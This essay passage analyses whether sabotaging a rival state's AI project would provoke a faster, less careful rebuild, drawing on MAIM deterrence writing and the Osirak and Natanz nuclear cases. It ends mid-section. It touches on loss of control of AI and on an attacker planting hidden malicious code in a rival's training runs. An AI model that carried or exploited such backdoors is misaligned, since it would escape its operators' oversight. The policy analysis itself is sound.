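# Would a sabotaged AI project rebuild faster and less safely?

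## The claim and the steps it depends on

If one state sabotages another's artificial intelligence (AI) project, the victim may give up, or it may resume work sooner and more recklessly than the attacker expects. Sabotage means deliberate damage to a rival's project, from covert cyber operations to open air strikes. The worry about a reckless return comes from the history of weapons programs. After an attack, some states rebuilt theirs with more money, more secrecy and less restraint, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. A state that rebuilt an AI project the same way might skip the testing and oversight that keep accidents unlikely, and some of the accidents that AI researchers fear would also harm other countries.

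Developers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips that developers gather by the thousand in data centres. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the system. An attacker who destroys a data centre may therefore stop the training of the next system but leave the previous one intact.

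Developers also do alignment work and evaluation. Alignment work is research and training meant to make a system pursue what its developers intend. Evaluation tests what a system can do and how it behaves. A project needs some of both to produce anything usable. Its safety margin is the additional time, staff, compute and independent checking it devotes to lowering accident risk. The accident that matters most to the argument is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop in time.

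### Why a state might sabotage an AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of AI sabotage between states. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

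The argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to such a system could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not trust its promise to hold back. They think the most likely route to sole access is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans and a small lead grows into an overwhelming one. Humans would oversee little of the process, so a recursion is also a plausible way to lose control of AI, and even the leading state's allies would have reason to fear it.

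Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers with a motive for sabotage are also well placed to carry it out. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions as a ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, extends the ladder to more violent actions. His list runs from cyberattacks on training runs, through hired criminals who cut cables or damage grid connections, to the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. He thinks each rung is much less likely than the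 one below it.

No government is known to have adopted such a plan, but the idea has reached mainstream policy circles. In 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes. It covers competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across a wide range of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers responding to a Chinese lead with cyber sabotage and, as the last and most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. The same article mentions that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres.

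Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM's threat of sabotage to make states hold back from the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that this restraint will delay a destabilising superintelligence "for some years", until states can verify each other's conduct. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would drop the threats altogether and rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

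Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Unlike a state that has suffered nuclear retaliation, a state that has lost a data centre is able to try again. It still has its engineers and money, and it has a new grievance, so an attacker has to consider what it will do next.

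To judge how likely such attacks are, Delaney considers China attacking an American project and puts rough odds on three claims, each conditional on the ones before it: about 70 percent that China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence, 60 percent that it then mounts attacks which delay American development by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is then about 25 percent, though these numbers are one analyst's guesses. Wildeford and Delaney were more sceptical in an earlier paper, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objecting that AI development offers no clear red line comparable to a missile launch, and that fear of escalation could deter the saboteur as easily as the developer. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the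 Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treat the question as one of preventive war and set out the variables that would make a state more or less tempted to attack.

### Five steps from attack to harm

Suppose an attack does happen. For it to rebound on the attacker through a reckless rebuild, five things have to follow:

1. The victim chooses to rebuild.
2. It can rebuild quickly.
3. The setback makes it accept more risk.
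4. The added risk produces an accident.
5. The accident harms the attacker.

The whole sequence is less likely than any one of its five steps. If each step had a 70 percent chance of following from the ones before it, all five would occur about one time in six. These numbers are only an illustration, and a one-in-six chance would be alarming if the accident at the end were a catastrophe. But showing that the first two steps are plausible does not show much about the last three.

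**Choosing to rebuild.** In an objection to MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American policy research institute, and colleagues argue that a state which halts its own AI work loses about as much as one whose program an attacker destroys. If so, a state has little reason to stop either when threatened or after an attack. The main reason to stop is fear of a wider war. Delaney expects the American public to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about AI supremacy, though he acknowledges that hawks could present any concession as weakness.

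**Rebuilding quickly.** Developers can replace a destroyed data centre or move training to another one, as Wildeford and Delaney note, and they may still have the weights of earlier systems. How quickly they recover depends on which part of the program takes longest to replace, so an attack on one building would have very different effects from an attack on the chip supply. Moving to hardened or scattered sites would also take time and money.

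**Accepting more risk.** Hendrycks and colleagues hold that the pressure of a race makes states tolerate a higher risk of losing control. That claim is about races in general, and it doesn't establish that a state that has just lost a year will feel more pressure than it did before. Some kinds of sabotage could make the victim more cautious. Delaney suggests that an attacker might plant hidden malicious code in a rival's training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the victim unable to trust its own models. The victim would then have a selfish reason to test them more.

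**The accident, and whom it harms.** A project can cut its safety margin without causing an accident, either because the work it dropped was of little use or because it was lucky. Many accidents would also mainly harm the country that caused them. The attacker has most to fear from loss of control over a very capable system, which in Delaney's account could strip both countries of power. The project might have lost control even without the attack, so only the increase in that risk counts against attacking.

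The steps also affect one another. A long setback makes a quick return harder but may make shortcuts more tempting. A very long one may put the victim so far behind that hurrying becomes pointless.

### Determination, speed and finishing date

Discussions of attacked programs often don't distinguish between three outcomes: greater determination, greater speed and an earlier finish than the program would have reached without the attack. A more determined government can increase the budget, and its head of state can order the work directly, while engineers are still waiting for parts. A program can also move faster than it did before the attack but finish later than it would have without it.

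Some arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let *W* be the months of work left when the attack comes, at the old pace. Let *D* be the months the victim needs to get back to where it stood, and let *s* be the factor by which its pace then rises. Without the attack the project would have finished after *W* months. With it, the project finishes after *D* + *W*/*s* months, which is earlier only if

*s* > *W* / (*W* − *D*).

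Suppose a project has 36 months of work left when it is attacked and needs 12 months to recover. To finish earlier than it would have without the attack, it must then work more than one and a half times as fast as before. If it works 20 percent faster, it finishes 42 months after the attack, six months late. With only 18 months of work left, it would have to triple its pace to finish on time. If recovery takes as long as the remaining work would have taken, no increase in pace is enough.

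An attacker who had counted on a year's delay would still be disappointed with six months. The victim would have recovered sooner than the attacker expected but later than if nobody had attacked, and it is easy to confuse these two comparisons.

The calculation assumes that the project was on course to finish. If a program was drifting, or its government had never fully committed to it, an attack that provoked a real commitment could lead to the completion of a project that might otherwise never have finished. This is the strongest argument that an attack can hasten what it was meant to prevent, but it applies less well to an AI developer that was already racing.

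The source of the extra speed matters as much as its size. Suppose 6 of the original 36 months were safety margin, and the victim drops them but otherwise works at its old pace. After 12 months of recovery, it has 30 months of work left, so it finishes after 42 months. It would finish at the same time if it kept the safety margin and worked 20 percent faster. A rival that knew only the finish date could not tell whether the project had become better funded or less careful.

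### The case that delay makes everyone safer

The opposing claim is that a setback to a rival gives the world more time for alignment research and negotiation. Delaney argues that if attacks and threats lead to a long joint slowdown, the benefit depends on how much the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment and how good a future shared between the two powers would be. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a major pause could accept considerable danger to get one. Delaney also expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would agree to limit its own AI work in exchange for American restraint. If China attacked while racing ahead itself, he thinks the conflict would probably escalate.

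Other work gives this view some support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possible futures for AI development and rate their dangers by judgement rather than measurement. They rate the danger of losing control as medium if states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and as high if an American national project races for dominance or if today's light regulation continues. They also rate the danger of war as high in the sabotage scenario.

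Most of this support, however, concerns cases where the threat of sabotage works. A state that holds back because it fears sabotage has nothing to rebuild. The worry about reckless rebuilding applies only when the threat has failed and the attacker has carried it out. In that case, the opposing claim holds only if the sabotage causes a real delay, somebody uses the delay for safety work or talks, and the victim's haste doesn't cancel the gain.

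A state may also have to sabotage a rival repeatedly to maintain the delay. Barnett and Scher ask whether it could, since each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim to defend against it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Both claims can be true of the same attack. An attacker that gains a year on its rival may spend it on safety work, while the victim drops safety work to get the year back. Whether the attacker ends up safer depends on which effect is larger. Nobody can observe that directly, because no state is known to have rebuilt a frontier AI project after another state sabotaged it. The indirect evidence comes from the history of attacked nuclear programs, formal models of technology races, the behaviour of people and firms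 that fall behind in contests, and the conduct of AI developers under pressure.

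## Why Iraq committed more after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The attack lasted less than two minutes and wrecked the reactor before it began operating. Over the next ten years Iraq put far more people and money into a secret effort to build nuclear weapons. Critics of preventive attacks therefore cite Osirak as a warning, while defenders point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States and its allies in 1991.

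### What Israel destroyed

Uranium inside a running reactor partly turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate for use in a bomb. Iraq had asked France for a reactor well suited to that purpose, which could have supplied five to eight warheads a year. France would sell only a research reactor that made plutonium much less efficiently. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium it might have made. The last column below divides 5 kg, his figure for the most sophisticated bomb design, by each estimate to show how long one bomb would have taken. Iraq may not have been able to build that design, and a cruder bomb would have taken longer.

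| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, and thought one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

These figures don't account for monitoring at the reactor. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, visited every two to four weeks and would probably have installed cameras. To make one bomb, Reiter notes, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used fuel faster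 than research required, and France controlled the fuel supply. France also wanted to switch Iraq to Caramel, a low-enriched fuel that could not be used directly in a bomb and was poorly suited to making plutonium.

The supervision had gaps. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for some months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, and a wartime blackout could have blinded cameras. But some French technicians stayed throughout that period, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (The Independent, 2021) reports on declassified American documents suggesting that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the danger.

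It is harder to say how far Iraq's weapons effort had gone by then. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, announced that buying the French reactors was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter adds that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one, but that account comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official whose reliability other insiders dispute. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on newer Iraqi sources and concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the raid. In a Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she describes Osirak as a place to gain know-how that Iraq would need if it later acquired a better reactor without inspectors.

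These accounts may not conflict. Saddam could have wanted a bomb, and even ordered one, before anyone had organised a way to make the material for it, though Iraq had done some groundwork. Its scientists had studied uranium enrichment in the 1970s, and from 1979 it bought large quantities of uranium without reporting all of it, according to *Nuclear*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report. The group was the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

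### From Osirak to a secret program

Saddam decided to commit more to the nuclear program within months of the Osirak strike. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Jafar eventually ran the program. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build a nuclear weapon in secret.

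Jafar later told international inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst for uranium enrichment, and that Iraq could not have carried out the program without it. Albright, who took part in the inspections, reports the remark in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Jafar had an obvious motive to blame Israel for work that broke Iraq's treaty obligations. Still, the leadership chose enrichment in late 1981 and a new office began the research in January 1982, which fits his account, though these dates also come largely from Iraqi declarations.

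Enrichment raises the share of the isotope U-235 from less than 1 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent for a bomb. Iraq chose a method from the 1940s called electromagnetic separation. Powerful magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter U-235 atoms curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. According to Albright, the method appealed to Iraq because much of the technology was in the open literature, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and large static machines suited inexperienced engineers better than fast-spinning ones. Iraq also knew that the method was expensive and labour-intensive, and that it would take long research to produce anything useful. In 1981 it judged gas centrifuges, the more modern method, too difficult.

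Iraq at first kept pursuing plutonium. It tried to buy a replacement for Osirak, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay, but France declined to rebuild. In 1985 Iraq began designing its own reactor, Project 182, partly around equipment salvaged from Osirak. It gave up in 1988 because it lacked the heavy water the design required and because the enrichment teams were competing for the same engineers.

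Reiter gives the most often quoted figures for the program's growth, from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. He takes them from Iraqi scientists, including Hamza. Other sources support the growth in staff. The Iraq Survey Group counted no more than several hundred people in the enrichment office in 1982 and several thousand in the whole program by 1991, and Albright cites CIA testimony from 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The budget is less certain. Albright puts the cost of enrichment at more than $1 billion, which is consistent with a total of $10 billion but doesn't confirm it.

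Most of this growth also came late. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq took serious steps to develop its nuclear infrastructure only towards the end of its 1980–88 war with Iran. In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build its first large enrichment plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, and set up a team to study what a weapon would require. By its own account, Iraq formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988. The raid may explain why Iraq set up a secret enrichment program in 1981, but it explains the surge six years later less well. More immediate explanations are the approaching end of the war and the rise of Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who took control of the program in 1988.

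Iraq also changed how it hid its work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, because leaving would look like a confession. IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a ruin while the new work went on elsewhere. Reiter reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, and to build walls that would blow away under bombing and leave a frame for quick repairs. At Tarmiya, Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used.

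Concealment created its own problems. Iraq built a near-copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, using only Iraqi workers, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. It then discovered that it could not train enough people to run both, so it slowed work on Ash Sharqat.

The raid also made Iraq's nuclear program harder for Israel to monitor. Before it, French engineers sent daily reports from the site that worried Israel most. Afterwards, no outsider supervised the work that mattered. Hamza said in 2000 that destroying the reactor "relieved Saddam of any problems with the Non-Proliferation Treaty".

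### Where the program stood in 1991

After ten years of work, Iraq had built an impressive organisation but produced very little bomb material. By January 1991, it had installed eight of the 70 large separators it planned for Tarmiya. In their best month, they achieved about 5 percent of their intended output. Albright calculates that all Iraq's electromagnetic machines together produced about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no uranium at higher enrichment. A separate centrifuge team, which had extensive German help from 1988, had one machine running on a test stand.

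Iraq's quickest way to build a bomb was to use imported reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it ordered a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its civilian reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards, and build one bomb within six months. About 12 kg of that uranium was weapons grade, had come with the French reactors, and had survived the raid. The work was several months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Several inspectors thought Iraq could have finished a device by the end of that year, perhaps by the middle, if it had solved its remaining problems. A warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken much longer.

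The IAEA later found no sign that Iraq had built a weapon or made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of inspection reports. Braut-Hegghammer nevertheless places Iraq on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991, despite what she calls "gross inefficiencies". She concludes that the raid had mixed effects overall, triggering a covert weapons program that had not existed before but forcing it onto a harder and slower technical route.

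### Did the raid bring an Iraqi bomb nearer?

Defenders of the raid argue that it delayed Iraq's program. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, credits the attack with postponing the program for significantly longer than technical delays would have. Reiter quotes Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, who argued that the raid delayed Saddam just long enough to keep him from having a bomb in the 1991 war, after which sanctions and inspections shut the program down. On this view, the delay was valuable because later events made it permanent, which Israel could not have known in 1981.

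Reiter doubts that the raid delayed Iraq's bomb program much. He argues that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried to divert plutonium. If he is right, the reactor Israel destroyed was unlikely to have led to a bomb. His other reason for doubt is that the raid may have increased Saddam's commitment to getting one. That would count against the attack even if the reactor had been more dangerous than Reiter thinks.

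Reiter also answers Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid he considers the best. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq into enrichment, where it met obstacles it could not overcome, and that without the raid it could have spent the same resources on secret plutonium reactors. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Project 182 was probably a response to the raid, and its work on heavy water had barely gone beyond reading the technical literature.

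Some critics go further than Reiter and say the raid sped up Iraq's program. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes the commentator Paul Pillar, who writes that the secret program "accelerated through the 1980s" and came much closer to a bomb than anyone would have projected from Iraq's earlier activity. These critics are right if Iraq's program would otherwise have continued as it was in early 1981. But Iraq was at war with Iran and its ruler had wanted a bomb for years, so the program might well have grown without the raid.

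The better comparison is between two histories that start in June 1981, one with the raid and one without. Both leave out the invasion of Kuwait, because it led to the war that stopped the program. Albright projects that with the raid, Iraq would have enriched enough uranium for its first bomb by 1995. Without the raid, the date depends on other assumptions. The dates below are rough illustrations.

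| Assumption about Iraq without the raid | First bomb | Effect of the raid |
|---|---|---|
| It diverts plutonium from Osirak and nobody stops it | Late 1980s | Delayed the bomb by years |
| It trains staff at Osirak, then builds a secret plutonium reactor | Unknown | Could go either way |
| It starts secret enrichment in about 1982 anyway | About 1995 | Little difference |
| It starts secret enrichment years later, or never | After 1995, or never | Brought the bomb nearer |

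The late-1980s date is open to challenge. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, Israeli intelligence expected the reactor to start up between July and November 1981. Even at the CIA's low rate, Iraq could then have had 5 kg of plutonium by the end of 1986. Reiter argues that unsolved bomb-design problems would still have delayed Iraq until after 1991. But Iraq did not begin serious design work until 1987 and 1988, when it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. If it had been collecting plutonium from 1982, it might have started that work sooner.

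The answer therefore depends on whether foreign supervision of Osirak would have held and whether Saddam would have started a secret program without the raid. The evidence on supervision is fairly strong, which makes the first row of the table unlikely. There is much less evidence about Saddam's plans. Jafar's testimony and Braut-Hegghammer's findings suggest that the raid brought the secret program forward, but nobody can say by how many years. The raid clearly made Iraq more determined and probably did not delay a bomb by much. It is plausible but unproven that the raid brought a bomb nearer.

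Iraq in 1981 had an ambitious ruler, a few foreign-supplied research reactors and no organised weapons program, so the raid could turn a vague aim into a firm plan. An AI developer that is already racing has less room to increase its commitment. It also has no foreign supervision comparable to Osirak's, so sabotage would remove less oversight.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief gives a reason to think the opposite. It suggests that attacks are most likely to discourage states with little nuclear infrastructure and most likely to speed up the programs of states that have mastered the whole process, because those states can rebuild sooner and their elites have more invested in continuing. A leading AI power would resemble the second group.

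### Safety and quality in the rebuilt program

There is plenty of evidence about the quality of Iraq's enrichment work, and most of it points to poor quality. Albright's analysis of monthly progress reports shows short circuits, unreliable parts and constant breakdowns. Three experimental separators at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, effectively ran at their design currents only about 15 percent of the time in 1990. During the crash program, only about 20 of the 50 carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors in stock were good enough to use. Hamza told Albright that the electromagnetic team made a few grams of more highly enriched uranium in 1989 as a trick to quiet critics of its delays, and the production records are consistent with his account. These failures seem to come from inexperience, difficult technology and pressure to show progress, rather than from a decision to skip checks.

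The only evidence on safety is a few statements that Iraqi staff made to inspectors after the war, which is too little to compare accidents or working practices before and after the raid. The most useful statements concern the crash program, when time pressure was greatest, although Iraq was then reacting to the Kuwait crisis rather than to sabotage. Staff said they would have put irradiated uranium into the electromagnetic separators only if doing so posed no radiation hazard.

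They also planned to turn highly enriched uranium into metal in batches of only about 250 grams, both to lower the risk of an accidental chain reaction and to limit how much scarce uranium one failed conversion could ruin. But small batches wasted more uranium overall, and Albright thinks the method alone might have kept Iraq from making a second bomb.

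## How Iran answered sabotage by enriching further

Iraq had no enrichment plant when Israel bombed Osirak, but Iran had several, with thousands of working centrifuges, when four incidents hit its nuclear program between July 2020 and June 2021. Iran's case is therefore a good test of Braut-Hegghammer's suggestion that attacks are most likely to speed up the programs of states that have already mastered the technology. Iran described the incidents as sabotage or terrorism and usually blamed Israel, which did not officially claim them.

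A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier U-238 drifts outwards, and operators draw off gas slightly richer in U-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, Iran links about 160 to 175 of them into a cascade. Its main enrichment plant is underground at Natanz, in central Iran. A smaller pilot plant stood above ground on the same site, and a third plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain.

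The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67 percent enrichment and allowed only its oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, in the underground plant. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran broke the enrichment limit in July 2019 and was enriching to nearly 5 percent when the first of the four incidents occurred.

### Four attacks in twelve months

On 2 July 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, judged from satellite images that the main hall was probably beyond repair. Iran International's *Natanz nuclear site explosion was much more severe than initially reported* quotes their estimate that the blast had destroyed nearly three-quarters of the main hall. They expected a major setback to the mass deployment of advanced centrifuges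 "for years to come".

Iran responded by moving equipment underground. Eighteen days after the explosion, it told the IAEA that it would transfer three cascades of advanced centrifuges, 463 machines in all, from the pilot plant to the underground one, according to the IAEA report circulated in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020). In October it announced that it would eventually concentrate all its enrichment research in the underground plant. It also began a new assembly hall in a tunnel nearby, at the deep site now known as Pickaxe Mountain. Reuters' *Iran installs advanced centrifuges at underground Natanz plant, IAEA says* (2020) describes the transfer as a response to the fire and says the move slowed Iran's output of enriched uranium.

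The Washington Institute's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog Report Suggests Impact of Suspected Israeli Sabotage* estimates that the explosion set back centrifuge assembly by many months and Iran may have only just recovered by April 2021. The explosion did not stop Iran from adding centrifuges in the long run. At the end of March 2021, Iran was running 870 advanced centrifuges in the underground plant. By May 2024, it had installed nearly 7,400 at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024).

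On 27 November 2020 attackers ambushed and killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons research. They damaged no equipment, so there is no repair time to measure, and nobody outside Iran can say how much work depended on him. Iran continued to expand enrichment. Five days after the killing, it told the IAEA that it would install three more cascades of IR-2m centrifuges, an advanced model. In the same week parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less inspection unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran began enriching to 20 percent on 4 January 2021.

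The most destructive attack on working centrifuges came on 11 April 2021, when an explosion cut the power to the underground plant. A sudden loss of power can wreck machines spinning at high speed. The table shows how many cascades were enriching uranium there before and after the attack. The March figures are IAEA counts quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. The May and August figures come from two reports in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) series, and the November figures come from *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021).

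| Date in 2021 | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-4 | All cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| 24 May | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 25 August | 29 | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| Mid-November | 28 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The plant was therefore back to its old size within four and a half months, because Iran had spare machines. Albright and colleagues infer that Iran replaced at least half of the machines installed on the day of the explosion. Albright had earlier estimated that the explosion damaged or destroyed up to 15 cascades, or about 2,500 machines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The truth about the Natanz explosion impact revealed*. The same article reports that Iran had around 13,000 IR-1s in storage. Most of this reserve existed because the 2015 deal had required Iran to take the machines out of service. The exact losses remain unknown, partly because Iran had cut off the IAEA's access to its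 surveillance recordings in February.

Iran raised its enrichment level much faster than it repaired the damaged plant. On 13 April, two days after the explosion, it told the IAEA that it would enrich to 60 percent in the pilot plant. By 17 April, IAEA inspectors had confirmed that production was under way. The operators improvised to some extent. On 14 April they had almost finished preparing one arrangement of the cascades, but three days later they were using another, and they changed it twice more by 10 May. Iran declared that its first product was enriched to 55.3 percent, while an IAEA sample from 22 April showed up to 63 percent. Iran attributed the difference to fluctuations in the process. None of this is evidence that Iran neglected safety.

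Iran also promised more and better centrifuges, but was much slower to install them. Within ten days of the attack, it had told the IAEA that it would add six cascades of IR-1s and four of IR-4s to the underground plant. The IAEA found that by 25 August Iran had not begun to install any of the ten. By November it had installed one cascade of IR-1s, the oldest type.

On 23 June 2021 an attack, reportedly by drone, hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge. Iran stopped work there and resumed on a small scale in late August, according to diplomats cited by the Wall Street Journal, as reported by Israel National News. Production then sped up, but nobody outside Iran could tell by how much. The attack had destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran did not let inspectors install replacements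 until an agreement in December.

Iran again moved the work somewhere safer. In January 2022 it told the IAEA that it would make the parts at a new site in Isfahan, which a European diplomat called "better protected", according to The National's *Iran stops using nuclear site after attack, says UN watchdog* (2022). Iran took the machines from Karaj to Natanz and started a workshop there on 13 April, according to Crisis Group. WebJosh's *UN watchdog installs new cameras at Iran centrifuge workshop* reports that the workshop is underground.

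### Why 60 percent is close to 90

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent U-235, so 60 percent sounds like two-thirds of the way there. Measured by the effort needed to separate the isotopes, it is nearly the whole way. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in *F* kilograms of uranium, the feed, in which U-235 makes up a fraction *f*. It turns out *P* kilograms of product at fraction *p* and leaves *T* kilograms of waste, called tails, at fraction *t*. The work required is

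SWU = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*),

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

No uranium disappears along the way, so *F* = *P* × (*p* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*), and *T* = *F* − *P*.

Take 1 kg of 90 percent uranium as the goal, start from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, and assume tails of 0.3 percent throughout. The plant needs 218.2 kg of natural uranium. By the time it reaches 60 percent it has discarded 216.7 kg as tails and has 1.5 kg left. The work up to that point is

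1.503 × 0.081 + 216.7 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 188 SWU.

To go from 60 to 90 percent, the plant has to remove only another half a kilogram:

1 × 1.758 + 0.503 × 5.771 − 1.503 × 0.081 ≈ 4.5 SWU.

The total is 193 SWU, and the plant has done 98 percent of that work by the time it reaches 60 percent enrichment. The same method gives the figures for the other levels to which Iran has enriched uranium.

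| Enrichment level | Uranium left, per kg of final product | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90 percent | 1.0 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The shares vary a little with how much U-235 is left in the tails. In practice, a plant would leave far more in the tails of the last step. If those tails were 20 percent U-235, the share done at 60 percent would rise to 99 percent, but each kilogram of final product would need 1.75 kg of the 60 percent material.

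Going from 20 to 60 percent takes only 14 SWU in this example, yet it cuts the remaining work by three-quarters. Albright and colleagues take 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. They estimate that the two cascades Iran was using for 60 percent enrichment in November 2021 could do about 1,477 SWU a year. At that rate, producing 25 kg would take almost four months from 20 percent material and about four weeks from 60 percent. These times exclude the work of turning the uranium into a weapon and any delay in rearranging the cascades.

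They also assume that Iran had enough 60 percent uranium, but it did not in 2021. Albright and colleagues estimated that it needed about 40 kg, and it had 2.4 kg in late May, 10 kg at the end of August and 17.7 kg in early November. They thought, however, that by also using its 20 percent stock, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon in as little as three weeks. By June 2025, the 60 percent stock had reached about 440 kg.

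The arithmetic also explains how Iran could escalate within a week of losing much of its main plant. That plant made uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and Iran already had 1,773 kg of it in late May, enough feed for about three weapons. The pilot plant needed only a small part of that stock and two cascades that were already running. While the stock lasted, the damage to the main plant did not affect how soon Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium.

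An AI developer that lost its largest data centre might also be able to respond quickly. If it still had its model weights and some chips elsewhere, it could release a system it had been holding back for more testing, or put it to military use, long before it replaced the building. Training a better system would be harder without the lost compute. Iran had already done most of the enrichment work when it produced its stock of partly enriched uranium. Saved weights and training data are a partial equivalent, but nobody knows how much of the work towards a more capable system they represent.

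### How much of this was a response to sabotage?

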